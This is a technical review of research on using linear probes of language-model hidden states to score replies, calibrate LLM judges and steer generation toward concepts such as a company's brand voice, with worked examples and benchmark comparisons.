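Probes can also estimate how far to trust an LLM judge. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) trained linear probes to predict whether a judge's choice between two responses was correct. The training used about 23,000 labelled pairs and minimised the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one). For a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge on questions with a right answer, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.025 with the probe, 0.131 with the judge's stated confidence, and about 0.2 with the rate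 of agreement among ten sampled verdicts. Sampling also took about ten times as much computation.

The probes remained better calibrated than stated confidence on JudgeBench, a difficult benchmark outside their training data. On the easier RewardBench, stated confidence was better calibrated for all six main judges, because the probes were too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues consider this caution useful where false positives are harmful, as in medical advice. It may also be another case of the base-rate problem, since the judges were right more often on RewardBench than in the probes' training data. A company that uses such a probe to send uncertain cases to people should recheck its calibration whenever the cases become easier or harder.

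### Choosing the best of several drafts

A company can also generate several drafts of a reply and send the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N selection. This method needs no threshold or probabilities. The drafts also differ less in topic than unrelated replies do, because they all answer the same customer.

The gain depends on how well the score matches the concept. If the score and the concept both follow normal distributions with a correlation of r, the highest-scoring of N drafts is on average r × m standard deviations better than a random draft, where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal values. The value of m is 1.42 for 8 drafts and 1.77 for 16. With r = 0.5, choosing from 8 drafts improves the voice by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, and doubling to 16 adds only 0.17.

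The same formula applies to features correlated with the score. If the score also has a correlation of 0.5 with length, the chosen draft will be 0.71 standard deviations longer than average. A small bias toward long replies can therefore change the style of everything the company sends, even if it hardly matters when the score is used to flag errors.

### Reading the text or reading the judgement

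To get a representation to score along the direction, the company can run only the reply through the model, which gives a representation of the text. It can also ask the model to judge the reply and read the hidden state where the answer would begin. That hidden state represents the model's judgement of the text under that particular question, as well as much of the text itself.

Putting the question before the reply allows it to affect every hidden state in the reply, because in most language models each token draws information only from earlier tokens. If the question comes after the reply, the reply's hidden states are the same whatever the question is, and only later tokens can reflect it.

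Reading the text alone takes less compute when there are many concepts to score, because the company can store one vector per reply and take its dot product with each direction. This method also works with embedding models. Asking the model about the reply first requires a separate run for each question, but it lets the model compare the reply with a written standard before anyone reads its hidden state, so the probe doesn't have to find the concept in a general-purpose representation.

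Most of the evidence on response quality comes from prompting a model to judge the response and then reading the model's hidden states. Girrbach and colleagues, and Mukherjee and Sitaram, read the hidden state just before the judge gives its rating or verdict. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* also uses rating prompts, but its best results usually came from averaging the hidden states of all the tokens, which mixes states from the text with states from the rating prompt. These results don't show how well a direction would work on the text alone.

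### Changing the question

The question in the prompt also has to change for a concept other than quality. In one prompt, Girrbach and colleagues asked whether a response is good, and defined "good" as relevant, helpful, factually correct, safe, obedient to instructions and appropriate in tone. A helpful reply in the wrong voice would probably count as good. A probe trained on the editors' labels might still find the voice in the hidden state, but the model needs little information about voice to answer this question, so it may not represent it there.

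The company could instead include its style guide in the prompt and ask whether the reply follows it, since asking only whether a reply is "on-brand" doesn't tell the model what the brand sounds like. Including the guide should make the relevant differences easier to find, as long as it matches how the editors judge replies. If the guide emphasises warmth but the editors mostly reject jargon, the probe will start from a judgement about warmth.

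Changing the question also changes the hidden states, so the company would have to fit the direction and set the threshold again. Editing the prompt doesn't turn a quality probe into a voice probe, because its weights still come from quality labels. An LLM judge is more convenient because it follows a new rubric immediately. It can also explain its rating, although the explanation may not reflect how the judge produced it.

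### Prompted ratings and their alternatives

The simplest alternative to a projection score is to ask a model for a rating. Girrbach and colleagues tested this on 5,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Twelve judge models rated each response individually, ten times, with some randomness in the output. The most stable judges gave their most frequent rating for a response 70–80% of the time, and the least stable 40–50%. Removing the randomness would make the ratings repeatable but not more fine-grained.

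Coarse ratings produce ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B as judge rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, the same in about 42% and lower in about 7%. Counting ties as agreement raises the first figure to 92.6%. A ten-point scale reduced ties to 27% but raised errors to about 12%. Ties are a particular problem for best-of-N selection, where several good drafts may all get the top rating.

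Girrbach and colleagues compared prompting with three scores taken from inside the judge. The first is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, so a judge that gives 60% probability to 8 and 40% to 9 produces a score of 8.4. The second is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether the response is good. The third is the output of a linear probe on the judge's hidden state. Each method gives a response the same score every time and rarely gives two responses the same score.

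The table shows results for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. Pairwise accuracy is an average over ten benchmarks of human or GPT-4 preferences. FLASK and BiGGen are sets of responses that people rated individually. The last column compares each method's ranking of responses from 22 models with GPT-5-Mini's ranking.

| Method | Labels needed to fit it | Pairwise accuracy | Correlation with people, FLASK | Correlation with people, BiGGen | Rank correlation with GPT-5-Mini |
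|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-point prompt | No | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Probability-weighted rating | No | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Probability of "yes" | No | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

The probe beat the ten-point prompt at choosing between two responses and at ranking many, but its correlation with human ratings on FLASK was much lower than the prompt's. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training on good-or-bad labels pushes the probe's scores towards the extremes, which lowers their correlation with five-point ratings. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same probe did slightly better than the prompt on BiGGen. A company that wants to know how far off-brand a reply is, and not just which of two is better, should separately test whether the probe's scores measure this.

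On Phi-4, the probability-weighted rating matched the probe's pairwise accuracy without any labels, so it is the first thing to try. But on Qwen3 14B, a similarly sized model, the weighted rating's accuracy was 0.64, compared with 0.74 for the ten-point prompt and 0.78 for the probe. The probe seems most useful when a judge's output probabilities are unreliable.

### Small models as judges

*Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* tests whether a probe, a classifier trained on a model's hidden states, can let a small model replace a large one as judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered questions in mathematics and science, and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, rated each answer from 1 to 5 on consistency with the question, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy. The researchers then gave the rating prompts to models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and trained probes on their hidden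 states to predict DeepSeek's ratings.

The probe predicted ratings from Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states much more accurately than the model gave them when prompted. For ratings of logic on MATH, a set of competition problems, prompting had an F1 of 15% on the five-point scale and 51% at separating high ratings from low ones, compared with 59% and 84% for the probe. On open-ended instructions, which are closer to customer service, the F1 for separating high from low was 45–66% for prompting and 67–91% for the probe, depending on the aspect.

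These results support using a different question for each concept, but they don't show how much the question contributes, because both the prompt and the labels changed from one aspect to the next. Measuring the prompt's effect would require keeping the labels fixed and varying only the prompt.

The probes needed few labelled examples, usually under 100 for each rating, but finding them meant labelling many more. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek gave the top rating for fluency to 7,317 of 7,513 answers and the lowest to only 17. The researchers kept 17 answers at each rating, so they had 85 examples, only 17 of them for testing. A company has the same problem if 2% of its replies are off-brand, since its editors would have to read about 10,000 random replies to find 200 off-brand ones.

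The probes also transferred badly. When the researchers trained them on one of the two mathematics datasets and tested them on the other, F1 for high against low fell from 72–93% on the original datasets to 24–63%. In a test set with equal numbers at each rating, three-fifths of the answers count as low, and labelling every answer low gives an F1 of 45%. Six of the ten transferred results were no higher than that, so the paper's description of the results as comparable is hard to accept.

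### Human preferences beyond the verdict

Mukherjee and Sitaram used human labels instead of another model's ratings. They tested 50 judges on eight benchmarks, including the adversarial one on which their probes did much better than the judges' verdicts. On average, the verdicts agreed with people 57.7% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging raised this to 62.5%, and the better of two kinds of probe reached 72.1%.

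Most of the gain came from benchmarks where length predicts the human label. On RewardBench 2, a classifier that used only length was 96% accurate, better than either probe. The probes were barely better than averaging the two orders on benchmarks where length predicted little. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore recommend measuring how well length alone predicts the labels before building a probe. Based on their eight benchmarks, they suggest as a rule of thumb that a probe is worthwhile when length alone is more than about 75% accurate.

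Mukherjee and Sitaram also compared methods with the same number of human labels. With 256 labels, the probe averaged 68.2% over six judges and four benchmarks, against 61.7% for a prompt telling the judge to ignore length and position and 58.1% for a majority vote over five verdicts. In a separate comparison with 256 labels, LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute, reached 72.4% and the probe 63.4%. The probe beat full fine-tuning of a 24-billion-parameter judge on 3,349 labels, by 75.3% to 65.9%, but they had not tuned the training settings. With a few hundred labels, a probe may need the least compute but not be the most accurate method.

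The tests that showed no gain on single answers used 80 human scores from each of two benchmarks in Indian languages. On one of them, the average correlation with the human scores was −0.006 for the judges' own ratings and 0.017 for the probes. Neither method worked, so this result is weak evidence about cases where ratings carry some information. The correlation of 0.49 on BiGGen is better evidence that a probe can score single answers.

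Transfer failed here too. A probe trained on the adversarial benchmark lost 29 points of accuracy when applied to RewardBench 2, and training on several datasets at once added only about 3 points on a new one. Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that each new use needs its own small set of labels.

Probes that predict a judge's reliability seem to transfer better than probes that predict preferences. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) used probes to predict whether a judge would change its choice if the two responses swapped places. The four small judges tested changed their choice on 32–50% of 534 JudgeBench pairs. The probes had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.85 on those pairs and, without retraining, 0.69 to 0.85 on 1,802 comparisons from another benchmark. The labels require no human effort, since running the judge in both orders produces them. These probes probably transfer better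 because their labels describe the judge's behaviour rather than a dataset's standard for a good answer. A direction that scores each draft separately avoids the order problem.

Knowing when a score is unreliable can be as useful as improving it. Mukherjee and Sitaram simulated a policy of automating decisions only when they could be at least 90% accurate and leaving the rest to people. This automated every decision in RewardBench 2 and 88% of those in an easy benchmark, but none in the hard, subjective benchmarks. Brand voice may well be similarly subjective, in which case editors would still make most of the decisions.

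### Whose preferences the score predicts

A probe picks up its labellers' biases, and testing it on more labels from the same people won't reveal them. The same is true of labels from a model. The probes in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, for example, learned to predict DeepSeek-V3's ratings, so when DeepSeek misses an error, a probe that also misses it counts as correct.

Agreement with a model is also a poor substitute for agreement with people. Suppose a probe matches GPT-4 on 90% of yes-or-no decisions and GPT-4 matches people on 80%. The probe could match people on 70% to 90%, depending on whether it corrects GPT-4's errors or adds new ones when the two disagree. On BiGGen, the Phi-4 probe's scores correlated at 0.74 with GPT-4's ratings and 0.49 with people's. Noise in the human ratings may explain some of that gap.

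Human labels are not always better for training. Girrbach and colleagues tried votes from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and found the signal too weak to be useful. Probes did almost as well without preference labels when the positives were answers from strong models and the negatives were answers from weak ones. This method has no obvious equivalent for brand voice, because a stronger model doesn't write more like a particular company. The company could have a model label thousands of replies against its style guide, but it would still need a separate set of editors' decisions to check the resulting score against.

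## Changing a model's output along a direction

Steering changes what a model writes, whereas a score can only choose among drafts the model has already written. While the model generates a reply, a program adds a multiple of a concept direction to the model's hidden states, and the later layers compute the next token from the altered states. The company could use steering to make its customer-service model's replies more like the approved ones without retraining the model. However, directions that detect a concept well often steer badly, and in many tests a written instruction works better than steering.

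### The steering step

The basic operation is

h' = h + αv

where h is the hidden state, v is the concept direction scaled to length 1, and α is the strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept. In the two-number example from the first section, the off-brand reply at (1, −2) had a projection score of −1.0 on u = (0.6, 0.8). Adding 3u moves it to (2.8, 0.4), where its score is 2.0. The score always rises by exactly α, and nothing at right angles to the direction changes.

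Steering programs usually add the direction at every token the model generates. Each token affects the ones after it, so a small addition can change the whole reply.

The addition also changes the length of the hidden state, here from 2.24 to 2.83. Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, found it important to keep the length constant. They multiply h' by the old length divided by the new one, which here gives (2.21, 0.32) and a score of 1.58. This rescaling undoes part of the increase in the score and also shrinks everything else in the hidden state.

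Papers measure the strength of the change in different units. Braun adds the difference in means at its full length, which moves the average negative example exactly onto the average positive one. Xenos and colleagues set the strength as a proportion of the length of each token's vector. Von Rütte and colleagues tried 31 strengths between −128 and 128 on Llama-2, but had to search between −512 and 512 on Mistral, a model of the same size. Knowing which strength works in one model is therefore little help in choosing one for another.

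The choice of layers also has to be tested. Von Rütte and colleagues ranked the layers by how accurately a probe at each layer classified the training examples, then steered the top 8, 16, 24 or all 32. Steering 16 or 24 usually gave the best results. Davarmanesh and colleagues, however, got their best results on an 8-billion-parameter model by steering every layer.

Too much strength turns the output into gibberish. The hidden states at (1, −2) and (2, 1) are at right angles to each other, so they represent very different things. Adding 100u to both moves them to (61, 78) and (62, 81), which are only 0.6 degrees apart. The later layers then receive almost the same input for every token, and the information about what the customer asked is nearly lost. Rescaling doesn't help, because it leaves angles unchanged. Even much smaller strengths can produce hidden states unlike any that occurred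 in training.

### Scoring effect and fluency together

A test of steering has to measure the damage as well as the effect, since otherwise the strongest steering might score best. Von Rütte and colleagues divide the effect by the damage. The effect is the change in the share of replies that show the concept, and the damage is the relative increase in perplexity on 128 high-quality conversations. Perplexity is higher when a model gives lower probabilities to the actual words of a text.

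Von Rütte and colleagues found that the effect grows roughly in proportion to the strength α until nearly every reply shows the concept, while the logarithm of perplexity grows with α². If a strength of 4 raises perplexity by 10%, a strength of 8 raises it by 46%, and a strength of 16 multiplies it by 4.6. The ratio of effect to perplexity therefore peaks at a moderate strength. They fit a curve to this ratio and use the difference between the curve's highest and lowest values as a single score, the perplexity-normalized effect size (PNES).

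PNES has a blind spot. It measures how far steering disrupts the model's predictions of existing text, and a steered reply can be fluent without answering the question. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, the paper that introduced the AxBench benchmark, use an LLM judge instead. It rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean:

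score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a reply that is full of brand phrases but ignores the customer gets 0.

### Humour, creativity, quality and appropriateness

Most early work on steering dealt with truthfulness, partly because a labelled dataset already existed. Von Rütte and colleagues extended this work to humour, creativity, quality and appropriateness. For humour, creativity and quality, they used the examples with the most extreme ratings from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people had rated. Each concept had 512 examples, half positive and half negative, with three-quarters for training and the rest for testing.

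The study computed directions in four models with 7 billion parameters: Llama-2 and Mistral, each in a base version and a version fine-tuned as an assistant. For each model, it used logistic regression, the difference in means, and PCA of differences between random pairs. It used the first 16 tokens of each reply and treated every token as a separate example with the reply's label.

Logistic regression was the best detector. Fine-tuning made truthfulness, appropriateness and quality easier to detect but made little difference to detecting humour and creativity, probably because developers train assistants for the first three and not the other two. A model's behaviour could also differ from what a probe found in it. Probes detected appropriateness with about 90% accuracy in the Llama-2 assistant and 85% in the Mistral assistant, yet the Mistral assistant almost never refused a request.

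To test steering, von Rütte and colleagues generated replies to 64 test prompts per concept. For each concept, the table shows the setting with the highest PNES among 48 combinations of model, estimator and number of layers. The figures are the shares of replies that showed the concept when the model was steered at the greatest strength that kept perplexity below 10.

| Concept | Steering away | Steering towards |
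|---|---|---|
| Humour | 26% | 84% |
| Truthfulness | 22% | 78% |
| Appropriateness | 30% | 73% |
| Quality | 0% | 72% |
| Creativity | 24% | 53% |

These effects are large, but each concept needed its own search for a setting, and no setting worked consistently across concepts or models. Von Rütte and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet predict whether a given setting will have the desired effect, or any effect. The classifiers used to score the replies also made mistakes. The creativity classifier was only 82% accurate on labelled examples, which may partly explain the narrow range for creativity.

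Humour is the closest of these concepts to a brand's voice, but the scores can miss factual errors in a humorous reply if the classifier checks only for humour. When someone asked how to draw a line in design software, the unsteered Llama-2 assistant named the right command. The humorous version joked about good news and bad news, then wrongly said that the software had no built-in feature for creating lines.

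Better detection led to clearly better steering only for truthfulness. For the other concepts, a direction's accuracy was weakly related or unrelated to its PNES. Logistic regression detected the concepts best, but the difference in means had the highest average PNES over the five concepts in all four models. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the best steering directions lie near the difference in means.

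### Why the appropriateness direction changed compliance

The appropriateness examples came from real user requests, half of them harmful and half benign. Von Rütte and colleagues had a model write two replies to each request, one that complied and one that refused. They labelled a reply appropriate if it complied with a benign request or refused a harmful one, and inappropriate otherwise.

Steering towards appropriateness changed the models' general compliance, making them more likely to comply, or more likely to refuse, whether a request was benign or harmful. It should have made them more willing to help with benign requests and less willing to help with harmful ones.

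The design of the contrast set suggests why. Let R be 1 for a benign request and −1 for a harmful one, and let S be 1 for a compliant reply and −1 for a refusal. Suppose that a model's representation of a conversation is simply the sum of a part for the request and a part for the reply:

x = m + aR + bS

where m, a and b are fixed vectors. Half the appropriate examples have R = S = 1 and half have R = S = −1, so both R and S average zero and the average representation is m. The inappropriate examples have R = 1 with S = −1, or R = −1 with S = 1, and their average is also m. The difference in means is zero, even though the model represents both the request and the reply perfectly.

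A direction for appropriateness needs a further term for the combination of the two:

x = m + aR + bS + cRS

The product RS is 1 for every appropriate example and −1 for every inappropriate one, so the difference in means is now 2c. The high detection accuracy is evidence that the models encode such a product term. Without this term, the averages of the four kinds of conversation form a parallelogram with the appropriate kinds at opposite corners, and a linear classifier can classify at most three of the four kinds correctly, or 75%.

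However, c might not represent appropriateness. Von Rütte and colleagues produced the refusals by telling the model to decline every request as inappropriate. In one example, the model refused to discuss where AI stands on a sigmoid curve, on the grounds that the topic was not appropriate. A probe might partly detect how strained such refusals sound.

The compliance part, b, can also enter the direction through a slight imbalance. If 52% of the appropriate training examples are compliant but only 48% of the inappropriate ones are, S averages 0.04 in one group and −0.04 in the other. The difference in means is then

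Δ = 2c + 0.08b

Compliance dominates this direction if b is more than 25 times as long as c. That may be possible here, because compliant and refusing replies differ in their first words, which are the words the probes read.

If the replies differ most in whether they comply or refuse, PCA will return a compliance direction even from balanced data.

Steering with a pure c direction might still fail. It adds the same vector whether the request is benign or harmful, so the later layers would have to combine that vector with the request to produce opposite behaviour in the two cases, whereas a probe only needs c to be present in the activations.

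The paper is inconsistent about how complete the failure was. Its introduction calls appropriateness impossible to elicit, but the best setting in its results raised the share of appropriate replies from 30% to 73%. This could be a partial success, or the vector may again have changed compliance rather than appropriateness, since at the same strengths it took compliance from 0% to 98%. A model that refuses everything replies appropriately to every harmful request, and one that complies with everything replies appropriately to every benign one, so their shares of appropriate replies must add up to 100%. The reported shares add up to 103%. A shift from blanket refusal to blanket compliance would therefore explain nearly the whole increase if about 70% of the 64 test prompts were of one kind. This explanation is only a possibility, because such an uneven sample from a balanced set would be surprising.

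In the Llama-2 assistant, the share ranged from 53% to 94%. Treating every prompt the same way could produce 94% only if nearly all the prompts were of one kind. But without steering, this model complied with 48.4% of all test prompts, about the right proportion for a balanced set. The share may have been close to 94% before steering, in which case steering mostly lowered it.

The same problem can arise wherever the right reply depends on the message. A joke may suit a reply to a thank-you note but not a reply to a complaint. If the company fits a direction to suitable and unsuitable uses of humour, steering along it may only make replies funnier or more serious. It would be safer to classify the customer's message first and then steer towards or away from humour.

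### Detection, steering and prompting on AxBench

AxBench compares detection with steering on 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used 72 replies that express it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary replies from the model they planned to steer. Some negative examples in the detection test use a related word in a different sense, which makes them harder to classify.

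They compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction for each concept, which they placed before the user's request. For steering, they tried 14 strengths on five requests per concept and tested the best strength on five other requests. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
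|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

LoReFT trains small changes to the hidden states without changing the model's weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, jointly trains a single vector to detect the concept and to make the positive replies more probable.

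The linear probe and the difference in means detect concepts almost equally well, but the difference in means scores more than twice as high at steering. One reason may be that a probe's weights can include features that only cancel noise, as in the earlier worked example, where the better classifier was the worse steering vector. ReFT-r1 steers much better than either, although it is no better at detection. It is trained to change the model's output, while the other two methods don't use the output.

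Even so, prompting beat every steering method on average. Its score rose with model size, from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score for difference in means stayed at 0.24. Larger models seem to follow instructions better without becoming easier to steer with a simple vector.

AxBench may not be a good guide to more abstract concepts. A classifier that only counts words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so vocabulary alone identifies most of the concepts. Wu and colleagues took the concepts from an automatically generated list that they say is often skewed towards individual words and misses higher-level abstractions. A brand's voice is unlikely to be that easy to detect. It may also be harder to describe in a prompt than a bridge, which would reduce the advantage of prompting.

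### What newer methods changed

In 2026 several methods narrowed the gap with prompting. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the vector and its strength together, which removes the need to search for a strength afterwards. It adds the vector only to a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, and not to the reply. The altered prompt tokens still influence the reply, because the model draws information from them at every step.

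The table shows AxBench scores for the best version of each trained vector. The figures for Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, come from 100 concepts instead of 500.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 | not tested |
| Trained vector, every token | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
| Trained vector, prompt tokens only | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |

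Adding the trained vector only to prompt tokens beat prompting on two of the three models, though by only 0.04 on the largest. Most of the improvement in AxBench score over the difference in means came from training the vector, and restricting it to the prompt added much less.

Restricting the vector to prompt tokens mattered far more for the model's other abilities. Bao and colleagues tested models on school mathematics problems while using a vector or a prompt to push them to mention an unrelated concept. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97% of the problems without steering and 93% with a steering prompt. It solved 79% with the vector on prompt tokens and only 7% with the vector on every token. Losses like that would be unacceptable in a model that answers questions about bills and delivery dates, and the AxBench scores barely reflect them.

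Steering's one clear advantage in these experiments was that it was harder to override than prompting when the user's message asked the model to suppress the concept. Trained vectors applied to every token were the hardest to override, so a company might prefer one if customers try to make its model abandon the brand voice. But the vectors that were hardest to override also did the most damage to the model's other abilities.

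Xenos and colleagues built steering vectors from simple averages and removed the features that other concepts share. On AxBench, their method scored lower than prompting, with 0.78 against 0.97 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 against 1.03 on Gemma-2-9B. It did better than prompting on other concepts. On Gemma, it scored 89 against 77 for emotions and 82 against 70 for personality traits, on scales of 0 to 100. In 20-turn conversations, a model steered with the filtered vectors kept expressing the concept and stayed fluent, eventually matching the results of a system prompt instruction, while other steering methods drifted.

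The results for emotion and personality are encouraging for brand voice, which resembles a personality more than a topic. However, the prompts in this comparison were short instructions to focus on incorporating the concept, and prompts that described the desired manner in more detail might have done better. AxBench scores also aren't comparable between papers that use different judges. The difference in means scored 0.48 on Gemma-2-9B in Xenos and colleagues' experiments and 0.32 in Wu and colleagues'.

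The company should probably try a prompt with its style guide and some approved replies before trying steering. A prompt works with any model, but steering requires access to the hidden states, which providers of closed models don't normally give. If the prompt is unreliable, for example in long conversations, the company can test whether adding a vector helps.

### Which behaviours steer reliably

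Average scores can also hide inputs on which steering backfires. Braun studied this with 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour. One set tests short-sightedness by offering $10 now or $100 after a week. For each behaviour, he computed the difference in means at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 assistant, using 250 pairs of prompts that differed only in the answer at the end. He then steered the model with this vector on 500 new questions and measured how far its preference shifted towards the intended answer.

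Steering shifted about a third of all answers the wrong way. The proportion ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour, and 50% is no better than steering at random. A company that checks only the average effect could therefore approve a vector that makes many individual replies worse.

Two properties of the training examples predicted which behaviours could be steered well. The first is agreement, which Braun measures as the average cosine between each pair's vector and the mean of all the pairs' vectors. A single vector summarises the pairs well only when they differ in nearly the same direction. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

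Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from the method itself. If all the individual differences have length 1, the length of their average equals their average cosine with it. Braun adds this average at its full length, so lower agreement also means a weaker push. But a weaker push doesn't explain why more answers move the wrong way when agreement is low, so agreement must also reflect something about the direction itself.

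The second predictor is how well the positive and negative examples separate along the difference in means. They formed two distinct clusters for the behaviours that steered best and overlapped heavily for those that steered worst.

A classifier can separate examples that overlap along this line. Logistic regression and LDA separated even the least steerable behaviours with little or no overlap, which may explain how a concept can be easy to detect but hard to steer. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because Braun fitted these classifiers to 1,000 examples with 4,096 numbers each and measured separation on the same examples instead of on held-out ones.

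Braun also tried to make steering more reliable by changing the training prompts. He compared seven formats, some with an instruction to show the behaviour and some with five worked examples. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07 between formats, but no format clearly steered better than the others. Behaviours that steered badly with one format tended to steer badly with the rest.

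Adding instructions and worked examples to the prompts raised the agreement among the training pairs but didn't make steering more reliable. Agreement may therefore be useful for comparing behaviours within one prompt format, but raising it by rewriting the prompts doesn't fix unreliable steering. Likewise, a brand direction computed from prompts with and without a style instruction would probably be very stable, but its stability wouldn't show that it steers well.

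The company could run both checks before it builds anything. The separation check requires only the labelled replies, and the company can hold out some of the 400 for it. The agreement check requires pairs, so editors would have to rewrite some rejected replies in the house voice. The company would still need to test generated text, because Braun measured shifts between two fixed answers in one model, and a predictor that works there may not work for whole replies.

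Braun suggests that steering is unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by steering along a curve. Their method maps the hidden state into a new space using products of its entries, moves it in a straight line there, and maps it back. The path in the original space is curved and can stay closer to the hidden states the model normally produces. On two small models, the method outperformed a linear method based on PCA for several behaviours and emotional tones.

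Part of Raval and colleagues' case for curvature is less convincing. They compare the distance between hidden states along a learned surface with the straight-line distance, and treat any ratio other than 1 as evidence against a flat space. But they measure the straight line in another neural network's compressed coordinates, whose scale can differ. If that network shrinks every distance by a factor of 5, a flat surface will give a ratio of 5. The steering results are better evidence for curved paths, though a method that beats linear PCA may still work less well than a trained vector or a good prompt.

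## Intended concepts and correlated features

A direction can separate approved replies from rejected ones, and even steer new replies towards the approved ones, without capturing the brand's voice. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) defines concept alignment as the degree to which a direction captures the intended concept. Alignment can fail because the representation has no linear information about the concept. The direction then classifies badly, which a test of its accuracy will show. Alignment can also fail because the direction follows features that merely occur with the concept. Such a direction may still classify well, so an accuracy test may not reveal the problem.

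Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues call a correlation spurious if the feature helps to predict the concept but isn't necessary for it. For example, most photos of horses show pasture, but a horse can also be on a beach.

### Three causes of misalignment

Suppose a model represents each reply as

x = m + aC + bF

where m, a and b are fixed vectors. C is 1 for on-brand replies and −1 for off-brand ones, and F is 1 or −1 for some other feature, such as being long or short. If F averages δ higher among the approved replies than among the rejected ones, the difference in means is

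Δ = 2a + δb

Correlated examples make δ nonzero, as in the earlier example of voice and length. The hardest case is a perfect correlation. Suppose the company changed its email sign-off the week it adopted its style guide, so every approved reply has the new sign-off and every rejected reply has the old one. A direction that tracks only the sign-off would classify all 400 replies correctly. It would also do well on held-out replies from the same records, because they contain the same coincidence. Only replies with the new voice and the old sign-off, or the reverse, could show that the direction doesn't track voice.

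The model may represent two concepts with similar directions, a and b. Let a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the company has balanced its examples, so δ = 0. The difference in means then lies along a. A reply's score along a rises by 2 when it changes from off-brand to on-brand, but it also rises by 1.2 when it changes from short to long. More balanced examples wouldn't help, because the overlap is in the model's representation. Logical validity and plausibility, discussed below, are a hard case of this kind.

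Other concepts overlap in meaning, such as toxicity and negative sentiment. Each can occur without the other, as in a polite complaint or a cheerful message full of slurs, but most toxic texts express contempt or hostility, which is part of what makes them toxic. Getting δ to zero would require filling the contrast set with cheerful abuse, and the direction would then describe an unusual kind of toxicity. Removing the sentiment component from the direction might also remove some of the toxicity. The right amount of overlap depends on what people mean by toxicity, so no calculation on the vectors can determine it.

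The three causes can occur together. If the overlap disappears after rebalancing the examples, the examples caused it. If it remains, someone who knows the concepts has to decide whether the model is wrongly combining two separate concepts or correctly representing a connection between them.

### The usual inference

The case for a direction v usually has four steps:

1. The labels express the concept.
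2. The two classes separate along v on held-out data.
3. So v represents the concept.
4. So v will mean the same on new text.

Step 1 fails if the labellers respond to something other than the intended concept, such as length. Agreement between them doesn't rule this out, because they may share the same bias. A company can, without contradiction, define "on-brand" as whatever its editors approve, so that their labels can't be wrong. But this changes the concept, and if the editors favour short replies, a score that also favours them is no longer an error.

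Step 2 is the easiest to check, provided the held-out examples are independent and nobody used them to choose the layer. Even then, a probe may do well because it has memorised which words go with which label and the same words recur in the held-out texts. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a check called a control task, which assigns random labels to words. If a probe learns the random labels almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy is poor evidence about the concept. For brand voice, though, word choice is arguably a large part of the concept.

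Most of the problems arise in step 3. Step 2 shows that some feature separates the classes in texts like the labelled ones, and step 3 relies on the assumption that this feature is the intended concept.

### Directions trained without the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested step 3 on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They chose 148 kinds of object, such as buildings, dogs and cars. For each kind, they used logistic regression to train a standard probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it, then tested the probe on 100 more of each. The probes' average accuracy was 81%, where chance is 50%.

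They then trained a second probe for each object without using any true examples of it. For horses, they ran the standard probe on more images that contained no horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses. These false positives became the second probe's positive examples, and its negatives were the same 50 images as before. On the same held-out images, with the correct labels, the second set of probes averaged 74%.

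The false positives suggest some of what the standard probes had learned. False positives for cars often showed roads and buildings, and those for buildings showed sky. The directions of the two probes had a mean cosine of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for sink and toilet, which often appear together, had a cosine of 0.44.

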